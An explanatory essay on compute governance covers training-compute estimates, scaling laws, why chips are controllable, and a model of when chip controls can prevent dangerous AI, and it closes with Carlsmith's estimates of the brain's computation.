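# How much compute dangerous AI needs, and what that means for governing AI through chips

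## Compute, AI training and the idea of governing AI through chips

Compute governance is the attempt to steer or restrain artificial intelligence by controlling the chips used to build and run it. The idea relies on a trend since about 2010, in which the most capable AI systems have come from ever larger computations that need thousands of specialised chips working together. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them or forbid their sale. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build an AI system capable of catastrophe. How well chip controls can prevent one depends on that amount and on how much computing power is available to people outside the controls.

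### Operations and operations per second

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into a task (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025). Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

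The difference matters for control because a small cluster can in principle finish a large computation if its owner waits long enough. Writers give these numbers in scientific notation, where 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient unit of hardware and reaches about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. One H100 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to perform 1e26 FLOP.

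### Training a model and running it

Most recent progress in AI comes from artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. During training, a language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

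Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study by nineteen researchers from universities, civil society and industry. Running models for millions of users still takes up most of the world's AI chips. The study cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference, which means running trained models, makes up 90% of its workload. Building a frontier model requires a large data centre, but someone who downloads or steals a copy can run it without one. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the most severe harms unless there are also rules on its development.

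Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller, more selective data, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the public data on AI training comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of models, chips and data centres. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute in post-training, which produced the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about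 tenfold and keep the same performance. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks.

Figures for training compute normally cover only the final run and leave out the experiments a company used to find its training recipe. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research computing at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press projections. Training compute figures may also leave out the compute used for a larger model that generated training data for a smaller one. An outsider can skip much of this only by copying a known recipe.

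### What a scaling law states

Developers spend so much on compute because the return has been predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates the size of a training run to the quality of the model. In its simplest form it reads:

L(C) = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would lower the remaining loss by about 11% again. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying the compute each time, but the improvement is predictable. The constants hold for one architecture and one training method. As methods improve, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

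However, loss is not the same as capability. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on particular tasks can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Some researchers think these jumps partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for a nearly correct answer. Others reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice. Either way, nobody can use a scaling law alone to find the value of C at which a model becomes able to do something dangerous.

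Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the rest of the growth came from bigger budgets, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to training time.

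### How to count the compute in a training run

Outsiders estimate training compute either from the design of the model or from the hardware, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out both methods. The design method starts from what happens when one token passes through the network. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

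training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 4e11 × 1.5e13, or 3.6e25, FLOP. That is close to the 3.8e25 that Epoch AI gives for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about this size. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula.

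The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the advertised speed that a real run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because no workload divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform 10,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6, or about 3e25 FLOP. The same run on 1,000 H100s would take nearly two and a half years.

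Hardware from 2026 is faster. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes a demonstration in which Nvidia trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at a sustained 1.3e19 FLOP/s. This is the speed achieved in training, so it needs no correction for utilisation, and 90 days at that rate would give 1e26 FLOP. A cluster about a fifth larger than the one in the worked example would therefore do three times the work. Such comparisons also depend on the number format. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an estimate that ignores the format can be off by a factor of two.

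### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 1e25 FLOP in a review that runs to the middle of 2025. Some of its estimates, with its later figure for Grok 4, mark out the scale:

| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1e25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8e25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4e25 |
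| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5e26 |

These numbers vary in quality. Meta published the details behind Llama, but OpenAI did not for GPT-4.5. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models of known size. The entry for GPT-4.5 may well be too low. The newsletter on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's pre-training cost at about $200 million, and a footnote suggests it was closer to Grok 4's $500 million. At Grok 4's price per operation, even $200 million would buy 2e26 FLOP. Companies rarely disclose such figures directly, but Willison (2025) reproduces a note from a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

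There is no comparable published estimate for the closed models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although it estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable figures for recent models and instead used a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total chip supply that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it could perform about 2e27 FLOP in 90 days. The largest run so far therefore probably used more than 5e26 FLOP, but how much more is guesswork.

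The benchmark method offers little help here because Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which also gain from the computation they use while answering. The largest training run also does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models of the time, possibly because xAI lacked some of its competitors' improvements in method.

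### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Tim Hwang drew attention to the political significance of computing hardware in 2018, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, an early series of essays on the subject, already treated compute as more governable than talent, ideas or data. Sastry and colleagues developed the argument around four properties, and rated the inputs to AI, along with the finished model, on each:

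| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters are detectable because they use so much electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 of the chips need more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American households. The buildings show up on satellite images and in applications for grid connections. But an image of a data centre does not show what its machines are computing, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. Smaller clusters are also harder to detect, since a single eight-chip server draws only about as much power as ten homes.

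Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and a chip busy with one customer's calculation cannot perform another's. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a later ban does not bring the copies back. The United States government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Restrictions on chips are also imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

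Compute, unlike the skill of a research team, can be quantified because chips can be counted and have a rated speed, memory size and connection bandwidth. Even outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), for example, gives figures for the capacity that five leading developers use.

Finally, the supply chain depends on very few companies. Only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

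The ratings in the table are judgements, and the people who made them had interests of their own. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the study by Heim, Anderljung and other contributors to it, warns that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and calls suspicion of bias healthy. Any such bias would not change the physical facts about power and manufacturing.

### The tools

Reporting rules require developers or cloud companies to tell a government about large training runs and clusters. A US executive order did this from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Licensing requires anyone who wants to use compute on that scale to get permission first, and critics expect it to protect established companies from competition. Export controls deny chips to whole countries. Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips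 to Chinese organisations, with exceptions for consumer hardware such as gaming chips.

Operators of monitored data centres would check who their customers are and what kind of work the chips do. Heim and colleagues think an operator could learn a good deal without reading anyone's data, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads files stored on site. Caps limit the size of a computation, either by law or in the hardware. For instance, chips could be designed to form fast connections with only a limited number of others, though no such chips existed in 2024.

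All these tools are meant for industrial-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing altogether, to protect privacy and ordinary users. They accept that dangerous systems that need little compute will probably require some other kind of control.

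## Why the amount of compute needed decides how much control chips give

Whether chip controls can prevent a dangerous system comes down to a comparison of three amounts of computation, all in total FLOP.

The compute requirement, R, is the least training compute needed for a given dangerous capability with the methods known at a given date. The compute outside control, U, is the compute used in the largest training run that an unmonitored actor could complete in a realistic time, for example on smuggled chips or on clusters too small for any rule to cover. F is the compute used in the largest run that anyone can carry out. At present, only a handful of companies with the biggest data centres can train at that scale.

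If R is below U, controls cannot prevent the dangerous system, because people outside the controls can build it. If R is above F, nobody can build it yet, so controls have nothing to prevent, although a cap on the largest runs could delay when F reaches R. Controls can prevent the system from being built only when R is between U and F, because everyone who can build it then depends on hardware that a government can find and withhold. Even then, controls may fail because the government does not recognise a dangerous run or wants the system for itself.

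The margin is the gap between R and U in orders of magnitude. If R is 1e27 FLOP and U is 1e24 FLOP, the margin is three orders of magnitude, so outsiders would need a thousand times as much compute as they could get.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that R is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude from 1e20 to 1e32, that U is 1e24 and that F is 1e27. The range spans twelve orders of magnitude, so the chances follow from counting them:

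| Position of R | Orders of magnitude | Chance | Who can build the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below U | 4 | 33% | Anyone, including people outside the controls |
| Between U and F | 3 | 25% | Only those with hardware that a government can control |
| Above F | 5 | 42% | Nobody yet |

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. If better enforcement lowered U to 1e23, the chance that R lies in the controllable range would rise from 25% to 33%, and the chance that R lies below U would fall to 25%.

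Better algorithms shift the whole range downwards. If they lower it by four orders of magnitude while U and F stay the same, R would lie between 1e16 and 1e28, with a 67% chance of being below U, a 25% chance of being between U and F, and an 8% chance of being above F. R would be as likely as before to fall in the controllable range, but the chance that anyone could build the system would be much higher, and the chance that nobody could would be much lower.

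An even spread also ignores some evidence. Developers have completed runs of about 5e26 FLOP without producing a catastrophe, which is evidence against low values of R for the methods they used, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried at any scale. Someone who expects today's methods to remain the best available should therefore put less weight on the bottom of the range than someone who expects a very different method to overtake them.

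### How the margin closes

The margin shrinks as R falls. If algorithmic progress divides R by a factor a each year while U stays fixed, the margin lasts

T = log(R/U) / log(a)

years. U is unlikely to stay fixed, because chips get cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. An outsider with a constant budget would then see U grow at that rate, and the divisor becomes log(1.4 × a). Starting from R = 1e27 and U = 1e24, the formula gives:

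| Yearly fall in R | Margin lasts, U fixed | Margin lasts, U growing 1.4 times a year | Time gained by cutting a fixed U tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Epoch AI puts it at a factor of about 3 per year for the pre-training of language models, and higher when improvements in post-training are included. Cutting hidden compute tenfold would be hard to enforce, and would gain about two years at a factor of 3 per year, or about seven months at the fastest rate in the table.

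The table starts when R equals F, the point at which the largest developers can first build the system. If R starts higher, the period in which controls can work begins later and may last longer, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the amount of compute a constant budget can buy. Suppose R starts at 1e29 FLOP and falls threefold a year, while F starts at 1e27 and grows fivefold a year. They meet after 1.7 years, at about 1.5e28 FLOP. If U grows 1.4 times a year, F would by then be nearly ten thousand times U, and outsiders would need another 6.3 years before they could build the system, compared with 4.8 years in the table.

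### Which danger, and on what date

R has no single value, because "catastrophe" covers very different things. One is a system that automates AI research. Another is superintelligence, a system far better than the best human minds at practically all intellectual work. A third is a model that helps someone make a weapon, for instance by guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. The amounts of compute these require could differ by many orders of magnitude.

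AI may not need to be general-purpose to help someone make a weapon. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, with specialised biological tools as an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 1e20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. If a tool trained with that much compute gave decisive help with a weapon, R for this danger would be one ten-thousandth of the U in the worked example. The same chip controls could still keep superintelligence out of outsiders' reach.

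A system that automated AI research would presumably find better algorithms faster than people do, which would lower R for the other dangers. The margin for superintelligence might then close much sooner than past rates suggest.

A value of R also needs a date. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 1e27 FLOP today takes 1e26 in about two years. The first crude version can need far more compute than one built after several years of refinement, and people who disagree about how much compute a dangerous system needs sometimes have different dates in mind.

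### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

All this assumes that the absolute level of R matters, but it may not if the largest developers always have better AI than everyone else. A cluster a thousand times larger than a small one can do more, and its owners might use that advantage to protect everyone else. On this view, what matters is the balance of power between large, responsible developers and small, careless ones.

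Pilz and colleagues worked out how such a lead could persist while capabilities spread. Their model has two steps. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for the price performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve over time, any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any fixed budget also buys better performance, which is called the performance effect.

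In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz illustrate how both effects operate together. They imagine three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a middling company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has moved well beyond it. Heim and Pilz call the time between the first developer achieving a capability and many poorer groups reproducing it a "critical period". In terms of the three quantities above, this is the time R takes to fall from F to U.

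Assuming constant budgets, if anything, understates the lead. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest spenders. They also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret, and some design their own chips.

Efficiency gains can even encourage the leaders to spend more. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, Epoch AI argued that demand for chips would rise, though some commentators had predicted a fall. Part of its reasoning was that DeepSeek's main innovations should also improve results at the largest scales, which would make large runs more rewarding. Spending on AI compute had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the leaders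 less because it mostly produces an access effect, making existing capabilities available to more developers.

Such a lead could be valuable for defence. The large investor could find and repair flaws in widely used software before weaker models exploit them. It could also run more copies of its models, and at higher speed. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this defence would always work. Some technologies favour the attacker, and even a very capable protein predictor may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They therefore want governments to prepare early to restrict such capabilities. Heim and Pilz list tighter control of access to compute as one possible way to buy time.

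### The case that large developers lose their lead

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling on performance would erode the leaders' advantage. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves performance on that task. Gundlach and colleagues argue that language models in general behave somewhat like this. They claim that "meek" models, which have a small, fixed budget, will approach the performance of the best models.

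Their calculation compares two developers who each begin with $1,000, enough for about 1e20 FLOP. One multiplies spending by 3.57 every year, roughly the historical pace at the frontier. The other never spends more than $1,000 on a run. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times a year. The meek developer's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations, therefore grows 3.9 times a year, and the leader's grows about 14 times. Performance follows a scaling law with a floor:

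L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never wholly predictable. Subtracting the leader's loss from the meek developer's cancels the floor and leaves

gap(t) = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 1e20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 1e20)^(−0.155)]

where t is the number of years since the two budgets were equal. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. It peaks after about 3.3 years, at roughly 0.20 units of loss. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, although the leader by then spends some $340 million on a run and the meek developer still spends $1,000.

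The timing depends heavily on the exponent. Using an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes only after about ten years. The direction of the result stays the same under such changes because it follows from diminishing returns. They call the years of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can focus on a few companies and those companies can learn to handle powerful models before the models become common. They also warn that small groups can use the same window to accumulate power.

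It is much less certain that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues propose calculating how much text an ideal observer would need, scoring both models' predictions, to tell with 95% confidence which model is better. The amount of text is inversely proportional to the gap. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is still only a sentence or two.

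They also fit a curve to scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Scores converge as loss does, but the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. A plan to cause a catastrophe has many steps, so the gap between models could close on single questions well before it closes on such a plan.

Their data from real models are mixed. Among models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best scores had moved quickly towards the best overall. That is evidence about the price of running models. For training, they had only parameter counts to go by, and the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning or for training on data generated by other models. The argument assumes that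 every model learns to predict the same body of human text, but these methods can teach a model things that the text does not contain.

### Absolute and relative capability

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the answer depends on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, again compares a developer whose effective compute grows quickly with one whose effective compute grows more slowly. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes and "mighty" if it never does.

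Any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. Metrics with no upper limit are usually mighty. For example, if performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the leader's advantage grows by the same amount every year. Fogelson and colleagues place the boundary between meek and mighty at log log C, where C is compute. An unbounded metric with reasonably regular growth is meek only if it rises more slowly than that.

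Two models can be almost equal on one metric and far apart on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, which is about ten times as long, even though its per-step accuracy is less than one percentage point higher.

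The right class of metric depends on the danger. For some dangers, most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed level of capability, and further improvement adds little. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If hardware and shared algorithms keep improving, small developers will eventually reach any such level, and chip controls will only have delayed them. Other dangers depend on how well an attacker competes, such as how many targets it can hit or how quickly it adapts to active defenders. A leader's advantage can last in these contests.

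This supports the main reply to the claim that only the balance of power matters. The ability to start a pandemic is an absolute capability. If a model can help someone make and release a new pathogen, it can still do so when a far better model exists elsewhere. Similarly, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, whether or not a supercomputer plays better.

But a champion who could consult the supercomputer would beat the phone. So the dispute is about whether the owners of the best AI would use it to protect everyone else, and whether protection is possible at all. There are reasons to doubt both. Making the world resilient to new pathogens would require many governments and companies to act together. The attacker may have an inherent advantage, and the owners may not try. Capable people and institutions have argued for years over gain-of-function research, which includes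 experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, without agreeing on a general ban. More intelligence would not necessarily have helped, because few of these institutions were applying the intelligence they had to that problem.

The doubt is more convincing for pathogens than for software. A company that finds a flaw in its software has a commercial reason to fix it and can distribute the fix within days. Protection against a new disease may require making vaccines and delivering them to billions of people. So a lead in AI could make up for the spread of hacking tools and still leave the world exposed to biological ones. Even when the leaders try to build defences, they need time. The time they have is the critical period, which depends on how far R lies above U, so the relative view still depends on the absolute number.

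### Whether only the first dangerous system matters

Another argument for disregarding small clusters is that the first dangerous system will have settled the outcome before anyone can reproduce it on modest hardware. That first system will probably be very inefficient and barely fit on the largest cluster in the world. By the time smaller clusters can run something similar, either it will have caused the catastrophe, or its developers will have kept it under control and can ask it for advice on handling its successors. If so, only compute near F needs watching.

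Recent history gives this some support. Pilz and colleagues point out that GPT-4, the first model known to have been trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, had abilities in mathematics and coding that no earlier model had shown. If language models remain the route to dangerous AI, the largest companies will probably still be the first to reach dangerous abilities.

The inference is weaker if dangerous AI comes from a new method. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a start-up could plausibly discover it. They would have good reason to get the method working on the machines they already had, because adapting it to a giant cluster takes a lot of money and engineering. Nobody knows whether any method would make small clusters sufficient.

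Such a discovery would also undermine the calculation of how long the margin lasts. If R declines gradually, it passes through the range between F and U, which gives governments some years in which controls can work. A sudden drop can skip that range. If R stood at 1e28 FLOP and a new method made training 100,000 times more efficient, R would fall to 1e23, from above F to below U in the worked example. The chips people already owned would then be enough, so it would be too late for a government to start restricting sales.

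The hope that the first system will help with its successors faces the same difficulty as the hope that leaders will defend everyone else, because even good advice protects people only if someone acts on it. The first developer, or its government, would have to spread defences or stop others from building the same kind of system, and other companies and states might resist either. If it used chips to stop them, it would again need R to exceed U. It would also have to guard the model, since anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than was needed to train it.

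## How much computation the human brain performs

Anyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model still has to run it, and the human brain is some evidence of how much hardware that might take. The brain achieves human-level ability on only about 20 watts, so some finite amount of computation must be enough. That amount is the speed, in FLOP/s, needed to run an existing mind, so it is not an estimate of R.

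*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate this speed. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would let a computer perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. This question concerns only the computer's outputs, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the computer would be conscious.

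Carlsmith compares estimating compute from the brain to planning a brick bridge when there is only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design could use. Likewise, an estimate based on the brain gives a sufficient amount of compute, but the minimum could be much lower.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A cell influences the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a model can leave out anything inside the cell that does not change them. For the synapses, the calculation is

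FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has about 1e11 neurons. Most estimates give each between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, which makes 1e14 to 1e15 in total.

The firing rate is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computation used an average near that, but the brain doesn't consume enough energy to sustain it. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but may be biased because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

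For the last input, the simplest model needs one operation. Each synapse has a strength, and when a spike arrives the computer adds that strength to the receiving neuron's running total. Eight-bit numbers would probably be precise enough. Real synapses are more complicated, since the effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher budgets 40 FLOP to capture this. Carlsmith allows up to 100. The two ends of the range are then:

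- low: 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s
- high: 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith assumes that it does this at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, so the cost depends on how detailed the model is and how short the steps are:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
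| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks flows of ions | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 |

He considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary and uses it as the high end, so firing decisions also come to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. The deep network in the last row is the main evidence for a much larger figure. It shows that one way of imitating a neuron takes a lot of computation, but another way might work just as well with less.

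Learning and signals other than spikes could add to the total. Learning changes the strength of synapses, but many of these changes are slow, so a model would not have to compute them at every step. The other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse among many cells, are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so Carlsmith expects them to add little. He therefore keeps his estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

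Carlsmith's range depends on neuroscience, which is very incomplete. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. Two researchers also applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor whose every state they could observe. They found interesting patterns but could not work out from them how the chip processed information. Earlier estimates of the brain's computation, from about 1e12 to 1e17, are weak support for Carlsmith's range, because most of them multiply the same quantities and would share any error in that approach.

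### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's second method, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He treated its job as detecting edges and motion:

1e6 output cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 1e9 calculations per second

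The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 1e12 to 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object will be and adapt to changes in light. Carlsmith roughly extrapolates that neural networks predicting the whole retina's output would need about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which implies 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. He treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, since the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

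Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs 1e9 FLOP per image. At ten images per second, roughly the human rate, that is 1e10 FLOP/s. If matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and the brain uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity for this task, the whole brain performs 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls both assumptions "very made-up", and others he considers reasonable give estimates from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

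The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so a device running on the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. If each operation erased only one bit, the limit would be 7e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives limits of about 1e21 FLOP/s for 8-bit operations and 1e19 FLOP/s for operations that erase as many bits as today's multiplier circuits do.

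This ceiling is not strict, because a machine can in theory carry out long calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain's operations may not resemble computer arithmetic. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP than the number of bits it could erase. He finds their arguments about how much energy biological hardware wastes more persuasive than the limit itself.

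The fourth method compares communication instead of arithmetic, because the speed at which a computer moves information between its parts can also limit its performance. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, treats each spike at a synapse as one step along a connection in a network, and estimates that the brain makes 2e13 to 6e14 such steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they could make. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but its ratio could differ. A looser comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that the brain communicates no better than an Nvidia V100, a 2017 chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

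Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. One H100 runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, so the range of 1e13 to 1e17 is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and 100 H100s, assuming the chips run at full speed.

### The case for one gaming card

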